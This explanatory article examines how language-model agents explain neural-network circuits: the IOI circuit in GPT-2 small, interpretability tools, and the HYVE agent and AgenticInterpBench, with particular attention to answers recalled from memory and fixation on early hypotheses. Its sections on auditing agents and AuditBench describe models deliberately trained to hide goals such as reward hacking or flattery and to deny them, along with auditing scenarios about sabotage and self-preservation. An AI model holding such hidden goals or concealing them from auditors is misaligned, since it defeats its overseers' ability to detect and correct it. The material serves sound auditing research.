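# Reasoning errors of language-model agents in circuit analysis

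## Circuits and the agents that explain them

Circuit analysis explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the parts of the network that produce it and working out what each part contributes. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. Developers design the training process but don't specify the procedures the network learns, so researchers have to work backwards from the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test the hypotheses. When a test fails, either the hypotheses or the division into parts has to change.

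Until recently, people did most of this by hand. Algorithms can now do much of the work of locating a circuit, but explaining one is still slow because someone has to look through a large volume of experimental output, spot a pattern and design new prompts to check it. Several groups have begun to use language-model agents for this explanatory work. An agent here is a language model inside a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and fixed steps that let it run experiments on another network and act on the results. The agent ends by writing an explanation, and a wrong explanation can read just as well as a right one, so it matters where in an investigation these agents make mistakes.

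### Attention heads and MLP layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. The vector first encodes the token and its place in the text. Each layer then adds to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and rescaling them gives the model's probabilities for the next token.

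Each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head's query and key matrices determine which positions it reads from, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. If x_i is the residual stream that enters layer i, and h_{i,j}(x_i) is the output of head j in that layer, the attention step changes the stream to

x_i + Σ_j h_{i,j}(x_i).

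The outputs of the heads are added together, so an experimenter can remove or replace one head's contribution and leave the others in place. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer passes the vector at each position through a layer of neurons and adds the result back at the same position, so it moves no information between positions.

### Who gets the drink

The standard example of a circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, so it has 144 heads in total. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how the model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI.

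They generated their test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure is the logit difference, the score of the correct name minus the score of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. The model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time but gave it an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses a different measure and puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task at only roughly 80%, presumably because it counts a prompt as correct only if the right name scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other name.

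A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), striking out any name that occurs twice and saying the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that a group of 26 heads implements more or less this procedure. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write a signal that the name has already appeared. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where they steer later heads away from both occurrences of "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head within that layer, both counted from zero.

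Previous token heads and induction heads give the network a second way to detect the repetition. Negative name mover heads make the correct answer less likely, which may make the network's mistakes less confident. Backup name mover heads do little in the intact network but start copying the name when an experimenter disables the regular name movers.

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computational graph, made up of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Researchers test what a circuit can do alone by disabling everything outside it and running what is left. Wang and colleagues propose three criteria for judging the result: faithfulness (the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model), completeness (it contains every component the model uses for the task), and minimality (it contains no irrelevant components). Their circuit did much better than a naive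 alternative but failed the hardest of these tests. They also left the MLP layers intact. In early trials, disabling any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but disabling all of them after the first made the model unable to perform the task. Their circuit, the best known in the field, therefore covers only attention heads, and the role of the MLP layers remains open.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

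Heads and MLP layers are units of the architecture, and each unit may do more than one job. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads also mix roles. Many researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the network's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) that researchers take to represent one concept. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate model that searches for such directions by learning to express every activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Usually a language model then writes a short label for each feature from examples that activate it, and the label may describe those examples better than the feature itself.

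In the IOI sentence, an SAE might split the vector at the second "John" into one feature for men's names, another for repeated words and others that nobody can name. In the component-level account, head 3.0 and similar heads write a duplication signal at that position. Both describe the same computation in different units, and translating between them is not trivial. Wang and colleagues call their definition of a circuit coarser than an older one whose nodes were features. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* studies IOI in GPT-2 small again, using sparse features instead of heads.

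An attribution graph is a diagram for a single prompt. Its nodes are features active on that prompt, and its edges estimate how strongly those features influence one another and the output. The IOI circuit is meant to explain a whole family of sentences, and researchers traced its connections by intervening on the network. An attribution graph for the sentence about Mary and John covers only that sentence, and its edges remain estimates until someone tests them by intervening on the features.

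### What each tool measures

An agent that has to explain a component usually has four instruments, two for watching the network and two for interfering with it.

An attention pattern lists how much weight a head gives to each position. At the end of the IOI sentence, the name movers put an average weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. The pattern doesn't show whether these heads copy anything useful from that position, or whether the output depends on what they copy.

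The logit lens treats an intermediate activation as though it were the model's last one. It applies the final normalisation (LN) and the unembedding matrix W_U to a hidden state h and reads off a distribution over the vocabulary:

p = softmax(W_U · LN(h)).

The logit lens should rank "Mary" near the top when applied to the output of a name mover head at the last position. It is less useful for a duplicate token head, whose output is a positional signal that later heads use and that doesn't correspond to any particular word. Like attention patterns, the logit lens gives observational evidence, because it doesn't change how the network runs.

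Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how the output changes. The simplest version sets the contribution to zero. But zero is arbitrary, and later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual average output, so Wang and colleagues instead replaced the contribution with its average over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated and keeps what all such sentences share. Ablation gives causal evidence about whether the network depends on the removed information.

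Activation patching is also causal, but it substitutes specific content. The experimenter runs the model on the original sentence and on a counterfactual one, for instance "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". The experimenter then reruns the model on the original sentence, replacing one component's output with its output from the counterfactual run. If the logit difference drops sharply, the component carried information that distinguishes the two sentences. Path patching refines this method by changing the component's output only along chosen connections, which separates its direct effect on the answer from its effects through other heads.

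What a patch can reveal depends on the choice of counterfactual. Suppose the second sentence replaces Mary and John with Anna and Tom, so that the repeated name changes but its position doesn't. Patching a head that transmits "avoid the second name in the sentence" will change nothing, because the message is the same for both sentences. If the head transmits "avoid John", the patch will turn that into "avoid Tom" and should make the output worse. The S-inhibition heads seem to send both kinds of signal, so an agent that tries only one counterfactual may find only one of them. Even a large effect may be weak evidence for a hypothesis if rival hypotheses predict the same effect.

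### The loop, and two agents that explain circuits

An investigation of a component has the same stages whoever carries it out: observe the component, propose what it does, test the proposal, revise it, and report. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, a March 2026 preprint from the Technion, MIT and other universities, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that follows these stages. The agent receives 20 prompts for a task and a list of components that earlier research has assigned to the circuit, so it doesn't have to find the circuit itself. It takes one component at a time and can use attention patterns, the logit lens, activation patching and a function that shows how a prompt splits into tokens.

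The agent's initial instructions include attention patterns and logit-lens readings for ten of the prompts. In each round, the agent analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests experiments, giving a reason for each. On the IOI task, it also wrote its own prompts. It tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to test whether a head depends on verbs of giving, and used a company and a client instead of people in another prompt. The instructions require patching experiments and ask the agent to distinguish correlations from verified causes. The loop ends when the agent submits a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments. It outputs a one- to three-sentence description of the component and a summary of the evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 then groups the components by function, using these descriptions and their evidence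 without running new experiments.

Haklay and colleagues ran the system on six circuits from published work and had a second model, GPT-5, match the system's descriptions to those of the human authors. Two of the six are IOI circuits, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. For GPT-2 small they used 18 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backup name movers. The other four circuits compare years, complete acronyms, recall the colour of an object and track which box contains what. The baseline was a one-shot version, in which the same model interprets a fixed set of experimental results in a single pass.

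Published circuits are imperfect test material because a language model may have been trained on the papers that describe them. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem with a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench, released in June 2026. It has 84 circuits with 163 annotated components (120 MLP layers and 43 attention heads). The circuits come from small "semi-synthetic" transformers. An earlier project compiled short programs for tasks such as counting, sorting and matching into transformers, then retrained these so that their weights look more like those of ordinary networks while the program's variables stay in known components. The correct role of each component can therefore be read from the program. Khan and colleagues left out the collection's two IOI models because an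 agent might remember the answer.

The agent HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain) splits the loop into separate stages. It plans an observation and writes Python code to carry it out, states a hypothesis, plans and runs an intervention that could support or refute it, and returns a verdict. After a refutation, it returns to the hypothesis stage with access to the failed claim. It gets at most three hypotheses per component and at most five attempts at running code in each observation or validation stage. If no hypothesis survives, HYVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation and moves on.

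One of the benchmark's models computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. HYVE, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model, compared the outputs of the first MLP layer across tokens. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the outputs for other letters, which differed from one another by only 0.04 to 0.07. The agent proposed that the layer detects whether the token is an x. It then swapped the layer's output between an x and another letter, in both directions, and the benchmark model's answer moved almost all the way to its answer for the other token. This supported the hypothesis, which matches the program.

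Once HYVE has processed every component, it gives each one a short description and one of five role tags (indicator, aggregator, router, mapper or combiner), and it must also infer what task the whole circuit performs. The agent sees the tags only at this stage, so that they do not narrow its hypotheses. Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with three proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) and one open-weights model, Qwen-3-Coder-30B. They also added a case study on a ten-component arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, a model with ordinary training.

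The two systems provide complementary evidence. Haklay and colleagues study real networks but can compare the agent's explanations only with human ones, which may be wrong or already familiar to the agent. AgenticInterpBench has a dependable answer key, but its circuits are smaller and more orderly than most that ordinary training produces, averaging fewer than two components.

### Three agents with broader tasks

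The other three systems do not explain circuits component by component, so they give only indirect evidence about circuit analysis. They are useful because they expose problems that don't show up in a narrow task, such as choosing which lead to follow and deciding when to stop.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, trentbrick and colleagues, July 2025) introduced an investigator agent that Anthropic built to audit whole models for hidden goals. Its main test is an auditing game that Anthropic had earlier given to teams of human researchers. The agent gets a model trained to have a secret goal and wins if it uncovers the goal. It can chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In an extended version, many copies of the agent work in parallel and an outer loop pools their findings. The announcement does not name the language model the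 agent runs on. Because the developers also used the game while building the agent, its performance on the game may not carry over to other models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, preprint, February 2026) makes a similar task repeatable on a larger scale. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or arguing against AI regulation, and given additional training not to confess it. The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and is not the agent that Anthropic uses internally. It can always chat with the target, and in most runs it gets one further tool or set of tools. Some of these send unusual kinds of prompt, while others, such as an SAE and the logit lens, give access to the model's internals. The agent keeps a research log and a list of candidate behaviours. After it has written 25,000 tokens,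 the scaffold prompts it to narrow its findings to ten predictions, and a language model checks whether any of them names the true behaviour. Ten guesses is generous, so a success does not mean that the agent settled on the right answer.

Scribe, the agent of the interpretability company Goodfire, has the least fixed task of the five. It runs whatever experiment a researcher asks for in a Jupyter notebook, which keeps code, output and commentary in one file and holds a loaded model in memory between steps. The notebook is also its output. In one trial, the researchers gave it a genomics model, an SAE and the genome of *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. In another, it looked for the neurons that allow GPT-2 to recite the digits of pi. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes several months of such use. The post does not specify one underlying model. The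 autonomous version of Scribe builds on Anthropic's Claude Code software, and the notebook tool also works with the coding agents of OpenAI and Google. The post offers lessons from practice without controlled measurements, so it carries the evidential weight of an experienced user's testimony.

### Reasoning errors, coding errors and limits of the tools

An agent may report a false role for a head for several reasons. One is a reasoning error, which is a faulty step from the evidence to a conclusion, or from a hypothesis to the experiment that should test it. Suppose an agent sees that head 9.9 attends to "Mary" and reports, without any intervention, that this head produces the answer. The observation is accurate and the code ran properly, but the agent had no grounds yet for a causal claim. The inference is faulty even though the claim is roughly true in this case.

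In a coding error, the program does not carry out the plan. Khan and colleagues sort the failed runs of HYVE's code and list mundane causes: arrays of the wrong shape, misuse of library functions, positions that are off by one because of the special token at the start of the text, and a missing variable for the result. They rate the soundness of the test plans separately, by asking whether the proposed experiment would meaningfully support or refute the hypothesis, whether or not the code works.

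Sometimes the agent and its code both work correctly but the tool cannot show what matters, as when the logit lens is applied to a duplicate token head. In AuditBench, the SAE tool reports features from 50 generic prompts. One of the hidden behaviours is praising the work of Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. If none of the 50 prompts mentions Anthropic, the relevant features may never activate. The empty result is then a limit of the tool, but the agent makes a reasoning error if it concludes that the model has no hidden behaviour.

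Real cases often combine these faults. An agent that miscounts positions by one will patch the wrong token, see no effect, and perhaps conclude that the head plays no part in the task. The miscount is a bug, but the agent also shows poor judgement if it accepts a null result for a head that is supposed to belong to the circuit without checking the position.

The scaffold can also contribute to these errors. Haklay and colleagues tell their agent in the tool documentation that if a patch lowers the probability of the correct token, the component is "NECESSARY for optimal performance". The experiment does not establish this. A patch from the sentence in which Mary gives the drink makes a name mover write "John", which would lower the probability of the correct answer even if the network could perform well without that head because backup heads took its place. An agent that reports necessity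 on this basis is making a bad inference that its designers wrote into its instructions.

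## Recalling a published answer instead of deriving one

An agent can describe a circuit correctly without having learned anything from its experiments. The underlying language model may have been trained on the paper about that circuit, or the task may be so simple that the agent can infer a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone. The agent still runs patching experiments and cites them as evidence, so its report looks like one whose conclusions came from those experiments. Its score on well-known circuits therefore may not predict how well it will do on a circuit that nobody has explained.

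An agent can reasonably take a hypothesis from the literature. A human researcher who had read Wang and colleagues would also start from "this is probably a name mover" and then try to disprove it. The agent goes wrong when it reports a remembered role as a finding, or interprets an ambiguous result as support for that role.

### The IOI circuit from memory

To test whether Claude Opus 4.1 remembered the IOI circuit, Haklay and colleagues gave it the circuit's name and one example sentence, with no experimental results or web access. They asked which heads belong to the circuit and what each one does. Claude named the paper by Wang and colleagues and listed heads by layer and number. For five of the six published groups, its lists included all 16 correct heads, and the only errors were two extra duplicate token heads, 1.4 and 2.2.

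GPT-5, which judged the agent's descriptions, also recalled the circuit, though less accurately. It named heads 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers, but it wrongly listed 7.6 as an S-inhibition head and wrongly credited the work to Anthropic. A judge that recalls the published answer even roughly may treat a vague description as matching it.

None of this was visible while the agent worked. Claude did not say that it recognised the task, and most of the explanations did not use the original paper's vocabulary, though one description of head 9.9, from the one-shot version, used the term "name mover". Surprisingly, both systems got some of the heads wrong, although the model behind them could recite the answers. The agent's final explanation was that head 9.9 picks out human recipients of actions and carries structural information, not the identity of a particular name, whereas Wang and colleagues describe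 a head that copies the name.

Errors in a report are poor evidence that the agent worked from its data. The agent was instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results and may have partly complied, but the transcript doesn't show how much it relied on those results and how much on recalling the published answer.

### Guessing from the task

The result was different for the entity-tracking circuit in LLaMA-7B, whose prompts list the contents of several boxes and end with a phrase such as "Box F contains the". Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit several times, and each time it said that it did not recognise it and could not name the heads. Claude then sketched how such a circuit would have to work, with early heads tying each object to its box, middle heads storing the pairing, and late heads finding the box in question and copying its object to the end.

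In the published account, as in Claude's guess, earlier heads locate the right box and later heads fetch the object. But the earlier heads in the published account pass on positional information, which Claude's guess omits. Claude also placed the final copying in layers 8 to 11, as if the model had 12 layers, whereas the published "value fetcher" heads are in layers 14 to 29. A judge comparing short descriptions of function would not notice the wrong layers and could easily forgive the missing positional information.

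Much of the guess follows from the task, since any network that solves it has to find the box and retrieve its contents. Haklay and colleagues note that published circuit analyses cover only a few well-known behaviours, which leaves few hypotheses to choose from. Claude's denial also doesn't settle whether it had seen the paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, calls black-box tests for memorised material noisy and contested.

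### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether the IOI answers depended on the experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the tool results before the systems saw them. Each result became a mixture:

(1 − α) · original result + α · permuted result.

The permuted result contains the same numbers in random order. These numbers are the weights on each position for an attention pattern, the probability of each vocabulary token for the logit lens, and the change in each token's probability for patching. The evidence is intact at α = 0 and fully replaced by the shuffled version at α = 1. The experimenters ran the agent and the one-shot version at α values of 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, three times each, with different prompts and shuffles.

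Both systems' accuracy hardly changed up to a noise level of 0.7, then fell sharply. If they had only been recalling the paper's answer, noise should have made little difference at any level, so memory alone cannot explain the results.

The flat stretch below 0.7 may mean that the agent filled in the damaged data from memory, or that the data was still readable. The second explanation is quite plausible. On one prompt, head 9.9 put 0.81 of its attention on the correct name. Suppose the shuffle moves that weight to another token and gives the name almost nothing in exchange. At α = 0.7, the name keeps 0.3 × 0.81, or about 0.24, while the wrong token gets about 0.57. That prompt alone now points to the wrong answer. But if each of ten prompts has its own shuffle, the false peak lands somewhere different each time while the correct name keeps about a quarter of the attention, so the pattern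 is still visible when the prompts are compared. The correct answer is even easier to identify in the logit lens data, because the false peak there will usually be a word unrelated to the sentence. At α = 0.9, the name's share of attention falls to 0.08 and is easy to miss.

The sharp fall also does not establish that the systems derived their answers from the data, because a model could remember the right answer and still abandon it when every tool returns nonsense. The fall shows that bad evidence can lead the systems away from the published account. When the results are intact, the remembered answer matches the data, so a correct answer could come from either.

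A sharper test would supply coherent evidence for a different answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports such a test on agents that analyse gene data. Claude models answered 83% of the questions correctly from the question and background alone, and adding the data raised this by only 12 percentage points. When the experimenters reversed the evidence, the agents followed it in 58% of runs. This rose to 93% when anonymous labels replaced the gene names, which kept the evidence intact but stopped the agents from using their prior beliefs about each gene. The paper notes that anonymising also removes other cues, so prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation.

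The equivalent for circuits would be to renumber the heads, or to give the agent an S-inhibition head's results labeled as head 9.9. An agent that follows its evidence should then describe an S-inhibition head. Random noise can't be used for this test because it doesn't support any alternative answer.

### The agent against a single pass

Across the six circuits, an agent that could design its own experiments agreed with the human explanations about as well as a one-shot version given a fixed set of results. If the agent's explanations came largely from its experiments, it should have done better than the one-shot version.

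The agent and the one-shot version both run on Claude Opus 4.1 and so share its memory, which could raise both scores and hide a difference in reasoning. The tie could also arise because the fixed results are already enough to identify an obvious head, or because the human explanations contain mistakes, so that an agent loses marks for a better answer. The scoring also covers only the final answer. It leaves out the agent's ability to test its hypotheses on new prompts and revise them, which the one-shot version lacks and which Haklay and colleagues consider a key advantage. The tie therefore shows that the extra experiments brought no clear gain in agreement with published work, but it is weak evidence of how well the agent reasoned.

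Haklay and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no human explanation. They swapped the weights of pairs of heads and recorded how much the network's predictions changed, on the principle that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. A silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, then measures whether heads sit closer to others in their own group than to heads in the nearest other group. They report it for five of the six circuits:

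| Circuit | Published groups | Agent, mean | One-shot, mean | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Entity tracking | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The agent is ahead on the two IOI circuits and slightly behind on the other three, but most of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. This measure cannot rule out memory either, since a perfectly remembered grouping would get the published score. The best one-shot run on GPT-2 small reached 0.21, but the averages suggest that neither system usually reproduced the known groups.

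*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a much larger study covering more than 25,000 runs of scientific agents in eight domains, also found that the scaffold made little difference. The choice of language model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in performance and behaviour, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded runs. These results make it less surprising that an experimental loop added so little here, although they don't come from circuit analysis.

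### Circuits without a famous paper

The most direct remedy is to test agents on circuits whose explanations they are unlikely to have read, such as the semi-synthetic circuits in AgenticInterpBench. Khan and colleagues say at one point that taking the answers from the compiled programs avoids memorisation, but elsewhere they say only that the variety of tasks reduces the risk. The weaker claim is safer, because the programs and trained networks come from a public collection that a language model could have seen.

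An agent could still guess many of the role tags in this benchmark, because a component's type narrows the options. MLP layers are always indicators, mappers or combiners, and attention heads are always aggregators or routers. Of the 120 MLP layers, 72 are mappers (they transform the value at each position), and of the 43 heads, 32 are aggregators (they summarise several positions). A rule that called every MLP layer a mapper and every head an aggregator would get 104 of 163 tags right, or 64%, without running the network. Choosing that rule would require hindsight, but HYVE's tag accuracy of 67% to 79% is only 3 to 15 percentage points higher. The written descriptions are harder to guess, and scores on them range from 0.25 to 0.59 out of 1.

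Khan and colleagues also ran HYVE with stages removed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, tag accuracy fell from 79% to 72% without the observation stage and to 73% without validation, so most of the accuracy remains when either stage is removed. The paper does not report a run with both removed, which would have come closer to measuring how accurate guessing alone is.

Identifying the task of the whole circuit is easier still, because the agent sees example inputs and outputs. HYVE's instructions tell it to give the examples priority if they conflict with the mechanisms it has found. That is sensible advice for naming the task, but it lets an agent name the task correctly while misdescribing the components. Khan and colleagues compared HYVE with Claude Code on 31 tasks, giving Claude Code the same information without the fixed stages. Both scored 0.767 on task descriptions, although in four cases Claude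 Code worked from the examples without loading the network.

Another remedy is to use a real circuit described after the language model's training data ends. For their case study on Llama-3-8B, Khan and colleagues chose an addition circuit from *All for One* (September 2025), by Mamidanna and colleagues, and noted that the paper appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the proprietary models they used. Anthropic's pages differ on whether this is true of Claude Sonnet 4.6. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the model's data runs to August 2025, but the developer page *Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives that month only as the "reliable knowledge cutoff" and puts the training data cutoff at January 2026, so the model may have been trained on the paper.

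Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 8 of the 10 components correctly, and memory is still unlikely to explain the whole result. *All for One* reports that a few middle layers carry the operands to the last token, where the calculation takes place. That could suggest a role for the five heads that transfer operands. But the paper does not give the roles of individual components. Khan and colleagues worked these out with their own interventions, including the roles of four components they found to be redundant. Claude's correct descriptions of the redundant components are therefore hard to explain by its having read the paper.

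Any such test also goes out of date quickly. *Autonomous Research Agents* argues that the only lasting fix is to keep building new tests from material later than a model's knowledge cutoff. Haklay and colleagues' March 2026 preprint lists the heads and roles for all six of its circuits, and Khan and colleagues released their benchmark in June. Anthropic now gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of its newest models, so an agent built on one of them may already have been trained on Haklay and colleagues' answers, and perhaps on Khan and colleagues' too.

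## Settling on an early hypothesis

An agent with no published answer to recall has to think of its own hypotheses, and the first plausible one can shape the rest of its analysis. Hypothesis fixation means continuing to pursue an early hypothesis without seriously testing alternatives. It is a reasoning error even when the hypothesis is correct, because an agent that never considers an alternative has a poor argument for its answer.

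Fixation takes three forms. Suppose an agent studying the IOI circuit sees that an S-inhibition head attends from the end of the sentence to the second "John". First, the agent may generate too few hypotheses, for example by proposing only that the head copies "John" to the output. Second, it may keep a hypothesis after evidence has weakened it. If the head copied "John", ablating it should lower the score for "John", but the agent may see the score rise and attribute this to noise. Third, it may run only the tests its hypothesis suggests, such as checking on ten more prompts which name the head attends to, and never test how the head affects later heads. All three can lead to the same wrong description, so the final answer doesn't show which of them occurred.

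### Possible causes

One possible cause is that language models choose each token based on everything already in the context, including their own earlier statements. Once an agent has written "this head copies the name", it may be more likely to build on the claim than to drop it. A scaffold can strengthen this effect if it keeps early ideas in the context, for example in a running list of candidate hypotheses.

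This explanation is plausible, but neither Anthropic nor Sheshadri and colleagues tested it on their auditing agents. An experimenter could do so without much difficulty by stopping a run just after the first hypothesis, deleting the hypothesis but keeping the observations, and then continuing many times from both the original and the edited version. If the agent's own text causes the fixation, the agent should turn to alternatives more often in the edited runs.

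Prior beliefs from training may also explain why agents settle on an early hypothesis. The gene-data experiment in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* gives this some support, because agents followed reversed evidence more readily when they could not recognise the genes. An attention head's number could have the same effect as a gene's name if the agent remembers a paper about that head.

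Poor memory within a run may also contribute. Anthropic reports that its auditing agents sometimes have trouble keeping track of a long investigation, in ways that a human would not. An agent that forgets why it rejected an idea may go back to it, though the announcement does not connect this problem with fixation.

### The investigator that won 13% of its games

The most direct report of fixation comes from Anthropic, which tested its investigator agent and says that it struggles with fixating on early hypotheses. The agent had to find a target model's secret goal, which Sheshadri and colleagues describe as reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting flaws in how training rates the model's answers. A single agent found the goal in 13% of runs "under realistic conditions", a phrase that Anthropic's announcement does not explain.

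This judgement deserves some weight because it comes from the agent's developers. But the announcement gives neither the number of failed runs that involved fixation nor the method used to recognise it, so the 13% win rate does not measure fixation. An agent could also lose because it never used the right tool. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search, which looks through the target's training data by meaning, were key to winning. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. This fits the diagnosis, but extra attempts would help with almost any cause of failure.

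The abridged transcripts published with the announcement all show successes, so none is an example of fixation. In the investigator's transcript, the agent uses interpretability tools to form a hypothesis that the target recommends bottled water too often, checks the hypothesis, and writes "BINGO!".

An agent could easily get stuck at this point. Recommending bottled water is presumably a symptom of the hidden goal, not the goal itself. The agent's hypothesis is true, and every further conversation in which the target recommends bottled water would support it. But these conversations wouldn't help the agent identify the goal unless it also asked what else the target does and what these habits have in common.

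### AuditBench and the tool-to-agent gap

An audit can fail because the tools did not reveal the behaviour or because the agent did not use what they revealed. AuditBench lets researchers examine these explanations separately. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each of the 14 hidden behaviours in two ways, by training the target either on conversations that show the behaviour or on documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the targets not to confess. One uses answers with the confessions edited out, and the other, called KTO, also penalises the original confessions. The combinations give 56 targets. They ran the agent 16 times on each target with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 11,648 runs. An agent that could only chat with the target named the right behaviour in 35.5% of its 896 runs.

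Sheshadri and colleagues also checked the tools without an investigator agent. In one check, a language model that knows the true behaviour judges whether a tool's output points towards it. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5, the model behind the agent, sees the output in a single prompt and makes ten predictions without knowing the answer. They found that some tools do well in these checks but don't help the agent, and they call this the tool-to-agent gap. Part of the gap exists because a judge who knows the answer can recognise a clue that an investigator would have no reason to notice.

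Agents also make little use of some tools. In their March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues report that agents often call even a useful tool only 5 to 10 times before going back to ordinary conversation. Text completion lets the target continue raw text outside the chat format, but according to the revised paper, the agent never called it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Prefilling lets the agent choose the first words of the target's answer, but the agent often chose words that the target would probably have said anyway.

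Low call counts matter for tools like these, whose output depends on what the agent enters. They matter much less for the SAE tool, which takes no input and uses the same 50 prompts every time. Agents neglected text completion, though it could have given them the evidence they needed. When an auxiliary model wrote a large and varied set of prompts for the same technique, the overall success rate rose from about 35% to 58%. This result shows that the agents searched narrowly, but not that an early hypothesis was the reason, since an agent may ignore a tool out of habit before it has formed any hypothesis.

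The agents' response to false leads looks more like fixation. One configuration gave the agent 50 summaries of conversations produced by Petri, an automated auditor that turns short scenarios into long exchanges with the target. Petri's default scenarios mostly concern opportunities for sabotage, which have little to do with most of the implanted behaviours. Agents that read the summaries probed the target about a third as often as agents that could only chat. In half of these runs, the agents used their probes to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised.

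The summaries helped when they suggested the right behavior. Agents with Petri identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Overall, access to Petri lowered the success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. The targets and the underlying model were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that an early lead can draw an agent away from something it would otherwise have found. However, the lead came from a tool, so the comparison does not show that an agent's own first guess has the same effect.

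Another tool hurt the agents' performance more. It shifts the target's activations in a direction meant to make its answers more honest, but the altered answers often include false admissions of misbehaviour. Agents noticed that these answers differed from the normal ones and pursued the difference, and their success rate fell to 22.3%.

In other runs, the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion or none. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The SAE tool reported a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. Another target gets peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user).

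An agent could submit ten predictions, so it could have listed both sycophancy and rising enthusiasm. It still missed the behavior, which suggests that it never formed the right hypothesis or dropped it when narrowing the list. An agent that keeps a hypothesis after the evidence for it weakens uses only one of its ten predictions, so AuditBench provides little evidence of how often this kind of fixation happens.

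The same kind of evidence can lead to different conclusions in different runs. One target argues against AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. Agents investigated a version trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession. They found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool would have returned much the same list of features each time, including several about AI governance. Sheshadri and colleagues do not say why the other eight runs failed. They suggest that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models.

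### HYVE's first hypotheses

The results for HYVE look much better. Khan and colleagues asked whether its hypotheses followed from its observations. One author rated the hypotheses for 17 components from 10 tasks, giving 2 points if the observation fully supported the hypothesis, 1 if it supported only part, and 0 if the hypothesis contradicted the observation or was not based on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each averaged 1.94, with 16 hypotheses fully supported and one partly supported. Qwen-3-Coder-30B averaged 1.41, with 7 fully supported and 10 partly supported.

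Qwen often began with a sound but general observation and then added details that the observation did not support. The paper gives an example from a task that flags spam words. The agent saw that the first MLP layer was strongly active at every position and that a few neurons dominated its output. It then proposed that the layer gathers features from previous tokens. Nothing in the observation concerned previous tokens, and an MLP layer cannot read other positions by itself.

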